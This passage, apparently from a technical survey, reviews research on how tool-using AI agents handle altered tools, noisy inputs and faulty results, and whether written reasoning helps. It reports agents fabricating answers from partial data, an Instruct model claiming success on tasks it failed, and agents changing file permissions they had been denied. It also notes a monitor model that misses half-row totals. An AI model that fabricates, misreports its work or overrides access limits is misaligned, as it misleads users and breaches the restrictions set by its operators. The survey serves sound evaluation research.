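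The scoring may be partly responsible. In these tasks, the agent makes its call, receives the altered record and must return the expected result. An agent that returns the right values under the new keys might fail a strict comparison with the original record. The results on clean tasks, where nothing was altered, give this explanation some support. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved at least 97.9 percent of them in the other three groups but only 75.0 percent in the returned-data group, so the answer format for this group seems to be hard in itself. Reading a sample of the failures would help show whether the agents had the values right, and therefore how well the 46 percent measures sensitivity to layout.

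Runtime faults caused a different problem. The agents usually identified whether a retry made sense (94.9 percent) and what kind of failure had occurred (91.7 percent). They were less accurate at classifying the call as a success, partial success or failure (78.3 percent), and least accurate at choosing which result to keep (73.8 percent). In the Paris case, an agent making this last mistake would identify the timeout on the first attempt but still report the incomplete value from it.

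### Tracing a failure to its source

*ToolRobustBench* traces a failure back to its earliest faulty step. Its scoring program, which uses no language-model judge, first labels the visible error using a fixed list of checks. It checks whether the agent made a call, whether the format was valid, whether the named tool exists and is the right one, whether the required arguments are there with the right values, and whether the execution and what followed succeeded.

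The program then compares the label with two lists for the kind of change being tested, one of errors the change should cause directly and one of errors that can follow from those. If the visible error is on the second list, the program traces it back to the earliest stage that could have caused it, for instance from a wrong argument to the choice of tool.

| What changes | Most common source of failure | Share of failures | Visible error differed from the source |
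|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | Wrong tool | 89.1% | 35.2% |
| User's request | Wrong tool | 89.9% | 10.8% |
| Returned data | "Incorrect argument" | 91.7% | 0.3% |
| Runtime | Runtime failure | 97.6% | 63.8% |

"Incorrect argument" is a confusing label for the returned-data failures, because the call is already over when the altered record arrives. It probably means a wrong value in the result the agent hands back. The 0.3 percent means that these agents had almost always done the earlier steps correctly, so better tool descriptions would not have helped them.

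The figures in *ToolRobustBench* don't fit its suggestion that the 63.8 percent for runtime faults arises because late feedback exposes earlier mistakes in choosing tools or arguments. The program attributed 97.6 percent of the failures to runtime handling, so earlier mistakes can account for at most 2.4 percent. It seems more likely that the program found a wrong value and relabelled it as a runtime failure because its lists specify what a runtime change should cause. The attributions therefore depend partly on the designers' expectations.

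To check the attributions, the researchers took 98 failed cases and asked whether correcting the blamed step would have turned each one into a success. It would have in 71 cases (72 percent):

- all 48 cases with a single error;
- 23 of the 28 cases in which one error had led to others;
- none of the 22 cases with several independent errors.

The first group is weak evidence, since removing the only error in a run is bound to fix it. The 23 of 28 result is stronger evidence, and it is fairly encouraging. The correction worked in 96.1 percent of the returned-data cases but in none of the runtime cases, where the agent has to make several judgments and fixing one isn't enough. So the labels are a reasonable guide to what to repair, except after runtime faults.

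### When two inputs change at once

Live systems can have an ambiguous tool list and untidy data at the same time. *ToolRobustBench* tested five pairs of changes and compared success under each pair with success under each change alone.

| Severity | Both changes together | Harder change alone | Average of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 44.8% | 62.1% | 75.4% |
| Heavy | 20.0% | 29.2% | 50.7% |

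Combined changes did more damage than the harder one alone, and the benchmark reports this as evidence that the two interact. Some extra damage is expected even without an interaction, because an agent has to survive both changes. If they cause failures independently, its chance of success is roughly the product of the two separate success rates. At medium severity, the success rate was 62.1 percent under the harder change alone, and the average in the table implies 88.7 percent under the easier one. The product is 55 percent, about 10 points above the measured 44.8 percent. At heavy severity, the same calculation gives 21 percent, close to the measured 20.0 percent. Multiplying averages is crude, but it suggests an interaction at medium severity and hardly any at heavy severity.

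The two worst pairs combined competing answers in the returned data with either similar tools or a contradictory request. The changes in a pair may interact. For example, an agent that receives two temperatures can use the request to choose between them, but not if the request is contradictory too. For two other pairs, at one severity level each, success was 8 to 11 points higher with both changes than with the harder one alone. Combining the changes may have made the fault easier to recognise, or chance may have played a part, since each model attempted only 16 tasks per pair and level.

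### Noise in requests and noise in results

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of noise in requests and in tool results on longer tasks. They altered tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, in which an agent talks with a simulated user and operates tools, and from two sets of search questions. The noise in requests included ambiguity, contradictions and changes of topic, while the noise in tool results included failed calls, truncated data, wrong facts and irrelevant material. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over 25 model settings. Some models are counted twice because they ran with and without a reasoning mode.

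| Tasks | Clean | Noise in requests | Noise in tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 63.6 | 56.5 | 41.8 |
| VitaBench | 41.4 | 33.5 | 31.8 |
| Search questions | 36.4 | not tested | 29.2 |

On τ²-Bench, noise in tool results lowered scores by about 22 points and noise in requests by about 7, and tool noise did more harm in all 25 settings. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are generally more sensitive to tool noise. They suggest that a model can use its general knowledge to repair a badly worded request, but can't fill in a missing fact about the outside world that way. This is plausible, since a model that can read "temprature" as "temperature" still can't work out tomorrow's temperature from a failed tool call.

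The same explanation should hold for VitaBench, but there the two kinds of noise lowered scores by 9.6 and 7.9 points. Tool noise did more harm in 14 of the 25 settings, less in 5 and the same in 6. The larger difference on τ²-Bench may therefore have as much to do with that benchmark as with tool results in general.

The two kinds of noise also have no common scale. Wang and colleagues had a language model write the noise, and adjusted the model's instructions until the noise lowered the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while the tasks stayed solvable. The figures are therefore nearer to a worst case than to ordinary faults, and the search may have found more damaging text for tool results. For most models, noise in the middle of a run did more harm than early or late noise, so evaluators should record the step at which each fault occurs.

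### Why recovery rates differ so much

By contrast, *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (ICML 2026) seems to show that agents usually recover from a single changed tool result. The researchers took successful ReAct runs on HotpotQA, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with correct results. Across 3,175 such runs with three models and six kinds of change, 87.5 percent of the judged runs still ended in the right answer. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the conditions, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in 71 to 78 percent.

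In most of these recoveries, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. These silent recoveries made up 54.8 percent of the judged runs, or about five in every eight recoveries. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence but usually overlooked a wrong statement in fluent prose.

Differences in design from the HotpotQA experiment help explain why *ToolRobustBench* found a success rate of only 45.5 percent. Its agents get one call and must answer from the altered record, while the HotpotQA agents could search again. It also requires the whole expected result, whereas HotpotQA asks for a short answer. HotpotQA's questions are about facts from Wikipedia, which a model may remember from training, so some agents may have recovered by ignoring the altered evidence and answering from memory. That would explain some of the cases in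 which agents did not mention the alteration.

Starting from successful runs has an effect in the opposite direction, since some of those successes were lucky.

Being able to call a tool again isn't enough by itself, as an experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. They took records from nine e-commerce workflows, stopped each one just after a chosen result, and made versions in which that result was correct, plausible but wrong, or an explicit failure. This produced 167 sets of three versions. In their leading example, a tool that profiles a fan of local football returns "blockchain" as the user's interest because a video the user watched mentioned blockchain-based tokens. Ten models then continued from exactly the same history, with working tools.

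The silent errors cut success to roughly half of what the models achieved with the correct value. For all ten models, they also did more harm than an explicit failure at the same point. Some agents failed to notice the problem, some noticed but didn't fetch the value again, and some fetched it but didn't carry the correction through to the answer. An added component that checked the state of the task made agents notice and refetch more often, but final success improved only a little.

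A model can't have memorized an online shop's private data, which probably explains much of the difference from HotpotQA. Real use may be even harder than this test. Zhang and colleagues attribute such errors to changed data or updated tools, and a tool with a bad update will return the same wrong value on the second call, whereas in their benchmark the second call returns the correct one.

### Why partial data are worse than a refusal

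Success rates don't distinguish an agent that reports a problem from one that confidently gives a wrong answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a test to measure the difference. Their agents worked with real files, small databases and a local web server on 30 multi-step tasks, each designed with an alternative route to the answer. The researchers injected nine kinds of fault, which gave 2,100 faulted runs across four models. A language model graded each final answer as correct, an honest failure, or fabricated, meaning the answer asserted a wrong or unsupported value.

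The agents recovered in 19 to 68 percent of the runs, depending on the model, and fabricated in 6 to 26 percent. DeepSeek-V4 had the highest recovery rate and the lowest fabrication rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often (63 percent) but fabricated more than three times as often (19 percent), so a model that usually recovers can still fabricate often. The table shows results for some of the faults, in percent.

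| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Database locked | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38.3 percent fabrication rate for partial data may be too low, because the fault changed the data in only 223 of what appear to be 324 runs. In the others, the agent never made the targeted call or the result couldn't be truncated. If all the fabrications came from those 223 runs, the rate would be 56 percent.

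Kaynar and colleagues isolated the effect of the content by keeping the task and the point of failure fixed and changing only what the tool returned. With partial data, 42.0 percent of runs ended correctly, 35.2 percent in fabrication and 22.8 percent in honest failure. With a message that the data were unavailable, the figures were 60.5, 16.0 and 23.5 percent. In this comparison, more agents took the alternative route after the message, while more carried on with a wrong number after partial data, and about as many gave up in either case. The effect was weak for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which fabricated in 37 percent of runs with partial data and 33 percent with the message.

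Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts damaged data as soon as it receives them and bases its answer on them. In 91 percent of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. They also report that agents which retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for those that retried at most once. This difference is weaker evidence for the value of retrying than it looks, because partial data produce no visible failure, so those runs tend to fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent is like. When the tool simply refused the call, fabrication stayed between 11 and 15 percent however often the agent retried.

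"Fabrication" is a harsh word for some of these answers. An agent that correctly adds up the rows it received hasn't invented anything, and without a sign that rows are missing, it has little reason to check for them. The false total is just as harmful to the user, but the remedy is different, because an instruction to be honest can't help an agent that treats its data as complete. When Kaynar and colleagues added such an instruction, fabrication fell from 15 to 6 percent after a denied permission but stayed at about 40 percent with partial data.

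Wang and colleagues found that failed calls were the most destructive kind of tool noise. This doesn't contradict the results above, because the two studies measure different things. A failed call with no way around it, like the denied permissions in the table, can reduce successes more than other faults and still produce fewer false answers. An evaluator who reports only success will rank the denied permission as the worst fault, though a bank or a hospital would probably worry more about the partial data.

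### Wrong retries and abandoned ones

Zhou and colleagues' six runtime errors are all explicit, ranging from timeouts and rate limits to a notice that a parameter is no longer valid, and the agent gets one more turn. The 21 models lost 29 points on average, with individual losses from 17 to 58. Losses varied more between models than between errors. Larger models did not always lose less, as Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points and Qwen3-8B lost 29.3.

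After clean training, the 3B ToolRL model failed 808 runs. It abandoned 380 of them (47 percent), often telling the user to try again later. In the other 428 (53 percent), it made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with slightly different arguments.

The abandoned calls probably account for most of the harm. The model failed 36 percent of the clean tasks, so about 430 of its 1,194 runs with an error would have failed anyway, which is almost exactly the number of wrong calls. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the agent may also have abandoned some tasks it would have got wrong. Even so, developers should probably get the agent to try again before they work on the quality of the second call.

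Some of the "wrong" calls may have been reasonable. If an agent is told that a parameter is no longer valid, changing the arguments is the obvious response, yet Zhou and colleagues give credit for the original correct call. An evaluator who copies this test should write a separate answer key for that error.

In other cases, agents can be too persistent. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed agents to change the permissions on a file they had been denied access to, DeepSeek-V4's recovery rate rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent. Changing permissions is resourceful in a test directory, but on a company's server it would be a security incident if somebody had restricted the file on purpose.

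### Making silent errors visible

Agents handle visible faults better than hidden ones, so one natural fix is to put a warning in the result itself. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), four models completed 35 of 320 workflows with hidden faults (10.9 percent). When a detector added a notice to the suspicious result, they completed 90 (28.1 percent), though the other 230 still failed. The models had a general instruction to inspect unexpected results in both conditions, so the improvement came from the specific, timely notice.

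Kaynar and colleagues tried a second, stronger model as a monitor. It steps in after an error and checks whether the values in the final answer appear in a tool result or follow from the returned rows. Correct recovery rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent, and fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs because there was no error. A total computed from half the rows would also pass its check, since it follows from the rows the agent received.

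The right response to a warning depends on whether the history still contains the correct value. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) distinguishes refreshing, in which the surrounding program queries the environment again, from replanning, in which the agent reconsiders using the information it already has. Replanning could help the agent that misread the nested Paris forecast, since 17 is still in its history, but it can't restore rows that never arrived.

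A tool's supplier is often in the best position to help. *ToolRobustBench* recommends that results include the data's source and age and whether the call fully succeeded, in a form that a program can check. For the revenue table, fields such as `"rows_returned": 50, "rows_total": 100` would let the agent or a few lines of code detect that half the rows are missing.

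## How written reasoning could help or hurt, and how to isolate its effect

A line of written reasoning might have prevented the mistaken restaurant booking in the previous section. Before choosing a table, the agent could have written, "I need tomorrow's value. The current temperature is 12 and the forecast is 17, so outdoors is fine." But it could also have written, "It will be 12 degrees, which is too cold," and booked indoors. Reasoning can raise an agent's score, but it makes the agent more robust only if it reduces the drop in score when inputs change.

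### How reasoning could protect an agent

An agent that reasons can start by restating an untidy request. For example, it might rewrite "how warm tmrw in paris, celsius pls" as "city Paris, date 8 October 2026, unit Celsius". It can then copy the arguments from this version instead of correcting the request while writing the call, so the original wording should matter less.

Reasoning can also help the agent match the request to the schema. If the forecast tool is now called `svc_0417`, the agent can write that the description of `svc_0417` matches the forecast the user wants, while `get_climate` returns only averages. This makes the agent compare descriptions instead of choosing the most familiar name. After the call, it can check that the record is for the right city and date before it uses the number.

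Some evidence fits this account. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), agents that thought at length made few calls, and over 70 percent of those calls succeeded. Agents that thought briefly and called often did much worse. But these were different models, and the ones that thought at length were also the strongest overall, so long reasoning may be a sign of a good model rather than the cause of its success.

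Checking each result before planning the next step doesn't guarantee better recovery. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), when tools often returned nothing, agents that planned one step at a time lost about as much accuracy as agents that planned the whole task at once, and sometimes more.

### How reasoning could do harm

Each written step is another chance to make a mistake. If an agent writes five statements that depend on one another, and each has a 2 percent chance of an error that nobody corrects, about 10 percent of its chains will contain an error. An agent that answers directly avoids those steps but has to get everything right at once. Written reasoning therefore helps only if the individual steps are much more reliable than a direct answer, and a changed input can make those steps less reliable.

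*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes three ways in which thinking made an agent fail at tasks it could otherwise do. First, the agent did a calculation in its reasoning and reached a confident wrong answer without calling the code tool, which it used correctly when it didn't think. Second, it searched to confirm a strong hunch about part of a question instead of searching for the answer. Third, it sometimes decided that an online document was inaccessible without trying to open it. These cases were picked because thinking hurt, so they don't show how often it does.

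Reasoning also helps little if the agent has already made its choice and doesn't examine it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of reasoning models. The probe could predict with high confidence whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the internal activity toward the opposite decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. A misleading tool name might sway the decision in a similar way, although altering a model's internal activity is a much cruder intervention than renaming a tool.

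A decision that a probe can read early isn't necessarily final, and other experiments found decisions that formed later. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) measured how well a detector could pick out needless tool calls by Qwen3-4B. Its average precision, for which 1 is perfect, was only 0.083 at the end of the prompt but 0.676 at the end of the reasoning. For missed calls, however, the detector already scored 0.81 to 0.93 before any reasoning across the Qwen3 models tested. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that a model trained to reason decided whether to intervene mostly near the end of its reasoning, but when the model answered without thinking, the same decision was almost perfectly readable from the start.

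Reasoning can therefore change some decisions more easily than others. If the pattern in Qwen3 holds in other models, reasoning could prevent or cause a needless call, but the decision may already be more settled when the agent is about to skip a call it needs. Evaluators would benefit from counting needless calls and missed calls separately.

### A theoretical bound

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, try to calculate how much of an input change survives a chain of reasoning. They represent the request as a vector x (a list of numbers) and the model's state after step k as another vector, hₖ. Each step computes a new state from the previous state and the request, starting from an empty state:

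hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x), with h₀ = 0

The altered request is x + δ, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. Their main assumption, Lipschitz continuity, limits how much a single step can magnify a difference:

‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖

A step passes on at most γ times any difference in the state, and adds at most C times the difference in the request. They also assume that γ is below 1, so older differences fade. If εₖ is the difference between the original and altered runs after k steps, then after K steps

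‖ε_K‖ ≤ [Aγᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ) / (1 − γ)] × ‖δ‖

Here A is the largest possible difference after the first step, divided by the size of the change. As K grows, γᴷ shrinks towards zero and the bracket approaches C / (1 − γ). Wang and colleagues conclude that more reasoning steps reduce the effect of an input change but can't remove it, because the altered request remains at every step. If the final answer stays the same whenever the difference is at most R, the largest change guaranteed not to alter the answer approaches R(1 − γ) / C as K grows.

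The first half of this conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. The bracket is a weighted average of A and C / (1 − γ), and the second value gets more weight as K grows, so the bracket falls only if A is larger than C / (1 − γ). But both runs start from the same empty state, so the first step can add at most C times the change, and A can't be larger than C. With γ = 0.5 and A = C = 1, the bracket is 1.5 for one step, 1.75 for two and 1.97 for five, approaching 2. Under the paper's definitions, longer reasoning makes the guarantee weaker, up to a limit.

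The second half is plausible but also unproved. An upper bound limits how large the effect can be, so a bound above zero doesn't show that any effect remains.

The argument therefore depends more on the experiments. Four models answered mathematics and science questions under 11 to 29 different instruction prompts for each model and dataset, and the researchers measured how much the answers to each question varied. Variation generally fell as the number of reasoning steps rose. When the researchers asked for a specific number of steps, from 1 to 16, variation fell and then levelled off as the number increased. They had predicted this pattern, but they pooled the results over models, and models that write longer reasoning may be more consistent for other reasons. The models also didn't always write the requested number of steps, so the analysis uses the number they actually wrote, which depends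 on the model and the question.

A small test on ToolE, a tool-use dataset, has the same weakness because it compares an old model with a newer one instead of varying the length of reasoning. Scatter, which is 0 when all answers agree, was 0.383 for Llama2-7b and 0.121 for the newer Qwen3-8b.

To find out what determines γ and C, Wang and colleagues analyse linear self-attention, a single-layer simplification of the mechanism that real models use to combine parts of their input. In this model, the safe change is smaller when the vectors for the request and the state are larger. An appendix extends the result to a more realistic form of attention, but both versions leave out most of what makes tool use difficult:

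- The request stays fixed throughout the reasoning, whereas an agent's input grows with every record that a tool returns.
- The choice of a tool is a jump. If a small change of wording moves the agent from `get_weather` to `get_climate`, it receives a completely different record, so the difference can suddenly grow.
- Old differences fade when γ is below 1, but a wrong record stays in an agent's history.
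- No amount of later reasoning cancels a payment that has gone through.

### Errors planted in the reasoning

Another way to study the question is to corrupt the reasoning directly. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution to a school math problem from GSM8K and had them finish it. Each model received both a correct and a corrupted beginning, with 100 problems for each of five kinds of corruption.

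| Corruption | Example | Average accuracy, correct → corrupted (%) | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 9 × 4 = 15 | 96.4 → 78.4 | 58 |
| Changed unit | 240 minutes becomes 14,400 seconds | 94.8 → 86.2 | 33 |
| False claim about the author's view | The author supposedly thinks that 40 + 5 = 4 | 96.4 → 93.5 | 17 |
| Missing steps | The solution skips to "Therefore, the answer is" | 95.2 → 93.0 | 15 |
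| Irrelevant additions | Remarks about birth years | 97.8 → 97.4 | 6 |

Wrong calculations reduced accuracy the most, mainly in small models. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95 to 39 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not drop at all. In one problem, the corrupted solution included 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini continued from 54 and got the wrong answer. In another, it included 40 − 7 = 89, and Gemini 3 Flash flagged the mistake and used 33.

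A false statement can also do harm without being copied, if it leads the model to justify a misreading of the problem. One problem was about someone who adds five squats a day, and the correct answer was 45. After the false claim that 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B didn't use the 4. It reasoned that the daily increase must itself grow by five, and answered 60.

Two rows of the table need caution. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that many of the problems don't specify a unit for the answer, so some answers in seconds may have been correct but marked wrong. In the published example of irrelevant additions, the text still contains the complete solution and includes the answer several times. A model can pass by copying the answer, so the small loss is weak evidence that models can ignore noise.

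These results don't show the effect of changing an input. In *Fragile Thoughts* the question is intact, so a model can discard the given solution and solve the question from scratch. An agent with an altered request or record has only the altered version to go back to. It also wrote its own reasoning, including any mistakes, and may rely on that text either more or less than on text from someone else.

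*Fragile Thoughts* also starts with an error already in the reasoning, so it measures only how often models repair errors, not how often input changes cause them. The loss from an input change depends on both. If a reworded request caused an error in 10 percent of tasks and the agent repaired three-quarters of them, the loss would be 2.5 percentage points. The study has no condition without reasoning, so it can't show whether the models would have done better by answering directly. For agents, the closest parallel to this setup is probably a plan or summary that one agent passes to another.

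Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Brittlebench* about how often errors arise in the first place. They had GPT-5 rate the quality of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning on ordinary question-answering benchmarks. The average rating was about 89 out of 100 on clean questions and only roughly two points lower when the questions had typos, missing small words or extra spaces.

### Testing one model under four conditions

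To isolate the effect of written reasoning, the evaluator should run the same model with and without it on the same tasks, both clean and altered. If the agent in the 200-task example, which fell from 150 solved tasks to 130, answered without written reasoning, the evaluator would run it again with an instruction to reason before each call.

| | Clean | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 150 (75%) | 130 (65%) | 10 points |
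| With reasoning | 160 (80%) | 144 (72%) | 8 points |
| Gain from reasoning | 5 points | 7 points | 2 points |

Someone who tested only altered tasks would report that reasoning adds 7 points. That's true, and it may be all that a developer choosing a configuration needs to know. But 5 of those points also appear on clean tasks, so they reflect general ability. The protective effect is the difference between the two drops:

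protection = drop without reasoning − drop with reasoning = 10 − 8 = 2 points

The two measures can even give opposite results. If the agent had solved 170 clean tasks with reasoning and still solved 144 altered ones, it would have beaten the direct agent on both sets of tasks, but its drop would have been 13 points instead of 10.

A difference of 2 points between the drops with and without reasoning could be due to chance. Suppose that with reasoning the agent solves 26 tasks only in the clean version and 10 only in the altered one. The paired formula from the section on scoring gives a standard error of 2.9 points for this drop, compared with 3.1 for the direct agent. If the two drops are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(3.1² + 2.9²), or about 4.3 points. The 95 percent interval is therefore 2 ± 8.4 points, which is compatible with reasoning adding up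 to 6.4 points to the drop or removing up to 10.4.

Pairing each task's four results will narrow the confidence interval if the same alterations hurt the agent both with and without reasoning. Without that narrowing, it would take about 3,500 tasks to bring the margin of error down to 2 points. A suite of 200 tasks can detect an effect if reasoning removes most of a 10-point drop, but not if it removes only a fifth of the drop.

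Romanou and colleagues tested enough questions to detect a small difference. When they altered the questions, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 92.00 to 89.21 percent without chain-of-thought prompting and from 93.02 to 90.64 percent with it. The drop was 0.41 points smaller with chain-of-thought prompting (2.38 points rather than 2.79), a statistically significant difference that they describe as quite small. None of the tasks involved tools; the next section covers experiments on agents.

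Even this estimate is uncertain, because they left out any question for which their program couldn't extract an answer from the response. In their main results, the same three changes lowered the same model's score by 5.1 points on average, almost twice as much as in the comparison of reasoning. Different weighting of the benchmarks may explain this, but the changes may also have hurt performance most on the excluded questions.

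### What else can differ between the conditions

Models often reason without being asked. If an agent in the direct condition writes three sentences before its call, the test compares some reasoning with more reasoning, and will probably understate the effect of reasoning. Romanou and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-5 with minimal but not zero internal reasoning. A chain-of-thought instruction may also change very little in a model that already reasons at length. The evaluator should read a sample of the direct runs, report the number of tokens before each call, and turn off the reasoning mode where the model allows it.

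The conditions can also differ in output format. A direct agent might return only a tool call, while a reasoning agent might put the call inside a paragraph, where the surrounding program may fail to find it. Both agents should use the same format for the call itself. The evaluator should count a missing or unreadable call as a failure, as it would be in real use, and report the number of these failures in each of the four conditions. Excluding these failures can hide a drop in performance that occurs mainly on altered tasks.

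Written reasoning counts toward an agent's token limit. If the limit is 1,000 tokens and an altered request makes the agent reason for longer, some runs will stop before the tool call. Reasoning does cause these failures under that limit, but they don't show that the reasoning was wrong. Running a sample with a much higher limit will separate failures caused by running out of tokens from those caused by bad reasoning. Any extra computation might help, so it also makes sense to compare reasoning with another use of the same tokens, such as a majority vote over several direct attempts.

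Adding an instruction to reason changes the prompt, which could affect the agent's performance even without the reasoning. To estimate how much of the difference in performance comes from the added text, testers can run the agent with a control instruction of similar length that doesn't ask for reasoning, such as a reminder to use the listed tools.

Comparing different models introduces the most serious confound. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), adding tools to an agent that operates a computer from screenshots raised the score of a "Thinking" model and lowered that of an "Instruct" model. The Instruct model also invented tool names and more often reported success on tasks it had failed. Reasoning may not explain these differences, because the two models also had different training and the Instruct model's outputs were six to seven times shorter. A model whose reasoning can be switched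 on and off, such as Qwen3-4B, allows a much fairer comparison because its weights stay the same.

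## What experiments on chain-of-thought prompting have found

The four-condition design requires scores on clean and altered tasks, each with and without reasoning. The main experiments on tool-using agents report only some of these scores, usually those on altered or faulty tasks, so they can show whether reasoning helps an agent under difficult conditions but not whether it reduces the drop in score from clean to altered tasks. So far, reasoning has made little difference to how many tasks agents solve under difficult conditions, though in one large experiment it made them much less likely to give a false answer.

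### Reasoning about the arguments of a call

In *ToolRobustBench*, gpt-5.4-mini attempted 30 tasks with altered requests, once with the ordinary prompt and once with an added instruction to reason about the arguments of its tool call. It solved 21 of them each time.

The experiment tested the benchmark's diagnosis that most failures on altered requests begin with the choice of tool. An instruction about arguments had no effect, as expected if the diagnosis is right.

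Other explanations fit too. The model may already work out its arguments carefully without an instruction, or it may respond weakly to such instructions in general. A second prompt asking it to reason about the choice of tool would have helped to separate these explanations, because that prompt should improve results if the diagnosis is correct. The successful repair with aliases doesn't show which explanation is right, because it used different tasks and gave the agent new information.

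A test on thirty tasks can rule out very little. If the prompt fixed three failures and caused three new ones, the margin of error on the difference in success rate would be about ±16 percentage points. To reach the usual threshold for significance, the prompt would have had to fix at least six of the nine failures without causing any new ones.

That was not possible, according to the benchmark's own figures. Across the whole benchmark, about nine in ten of these failures began with the wrong tool. If the same proportion holds here, only about one failure had another cause, and a prompt that repaired every argument error would have raised the score from 21 to 22. The result therefore reasonably supports the diagnosis, but it provides almost no evidence about whether chain-of-thought prompting protects agents from altered requests.

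The comparison covers only altered requests, so it measures the score on those requests rather than the drop from clean ones. This matters less than usual here because gpt-5.4-mini solved 98.4 percent of the benchmark's clean tasks. Reasoning could hardly have raised that score, so almost all of any large gain on the altered requests would have come from better resistance to the alterations.

### Reasoning after a tool fails

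Kaynar and colleagues instead removed reasoning from agents that normally write it. Their four ReAct-style agents repeated the tasks with injected faults but produced their actions directly. The table shows the outcomes as percentages of 2,100 runs. The share of honest failures without reasoning was calculated from the other two figures.

| Outcome | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
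| Correct | 45.6 | 45.5 |
| Fabricated | 17.3 | 25.6 |
| Honest failure | 37.1 | 28.9 |

Removing reasoning left the share of correct answers unchanged but raised fabrication by 8.3 percentage points, or roughly 170 false answers. In effect, false answers replaced honest failures. Fabrication rose for all four models and all nine kinds of fault, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The margin of error on the 8.3 points is only about ±4, even if we count the three repeats of each run as one. But all the runs used the same 30 tasks, and the effect could be larger or smaller on others.

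Fabrication rose from 38 to 52 percent with partial data and from 16 to 28 percent with malformed output. Kaynar and colleagues explain this by silent ingestion, in which an agent accepts damaged data as it arrives. An agent that writes out its reasoning has a chance to note that a result looks incomplete and shouldn't be used. This explanation fits the partial-data results quite well, because an instruction to be honest, which doesn't help an agent notice problems, had made no difference there.

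Helping agents notice damaged data can't be the only way reasoning reduces false answers. If the two kinds of damaged data had about the same number of runs, they account for only around half of the extra false answers. The rest came from faults such as timeouts and denied permissions, where fabrication must have risen by about 6 points on average. An agent that receives a "permission denied" message has no hidden gap to detect, so reasoning may also help it report an explicit failure instead of guessing.

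Two details of the design leave some doubt about the cause. First, runs that produce no answer count as honest failures. If agents that reason run out of their 20 steps more often, they will fabricate less without having noticed anything, so it would help to know how many runs in each condition ended without an answer. Second, DeepSeek-V4 is a reasoning model and may still reason internally when made to emit actions directly, so its result may understate the effect.

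The paper doesn't show whether reasoning reduced the drop, because it reports no clean score for the agents without reasoning. The design includes 90 clean runs for each model in each condition, and Kaynar and colleagues released their traces, so another researcher could probably calculate the missing scores.

For many developers, the drop matters less than the rate of false answers. An agent that solves just as many tasks but gives a false answer in 17 percent of runs instead of 26 is clearly better if people act on its answers. Measuring only success would have shown no benefit from reasoning.

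### Reasoning instructions and ready-made plans

*ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, ICLR 2026) studied agents whose tools fail at random. It used 5,040 tasks built from 30 simulated software functions. At the base success rate of 80 percent, a task with three tool calls has about a 51 percent chance of meeting no failure (0.8³). The agent has ten turns to finish each task.

Each task comes with four prompts. The paper's abstract gives average success rates for three of them: 50.8 percent for chain-of-thought prompts, 62.1 percent for "optimal" workflow prompts and 54.3 percent for flawed workflow prompts. The rate for the fourth, the baseline, is 51.4 percent and appears on the conference poster by Ao and colleagues. The poster also breaks down the results for three of the four prompts by model.

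| Model | Baseline (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | Difference (points) | Optimal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5 | 56.1 | +5.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.0 | 54.3 | +2.3 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.5 | 51.7 | −0.8 | 65.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 54.3 | 51.1 | −3.2 | 60.1 |
| o3 | 52.7 | 48.9 | −3.8 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.8 | 43.6 | −4.2 | 66.1 |
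| Average | 51.4 | 50.8 | −0.6 | 62.1 |

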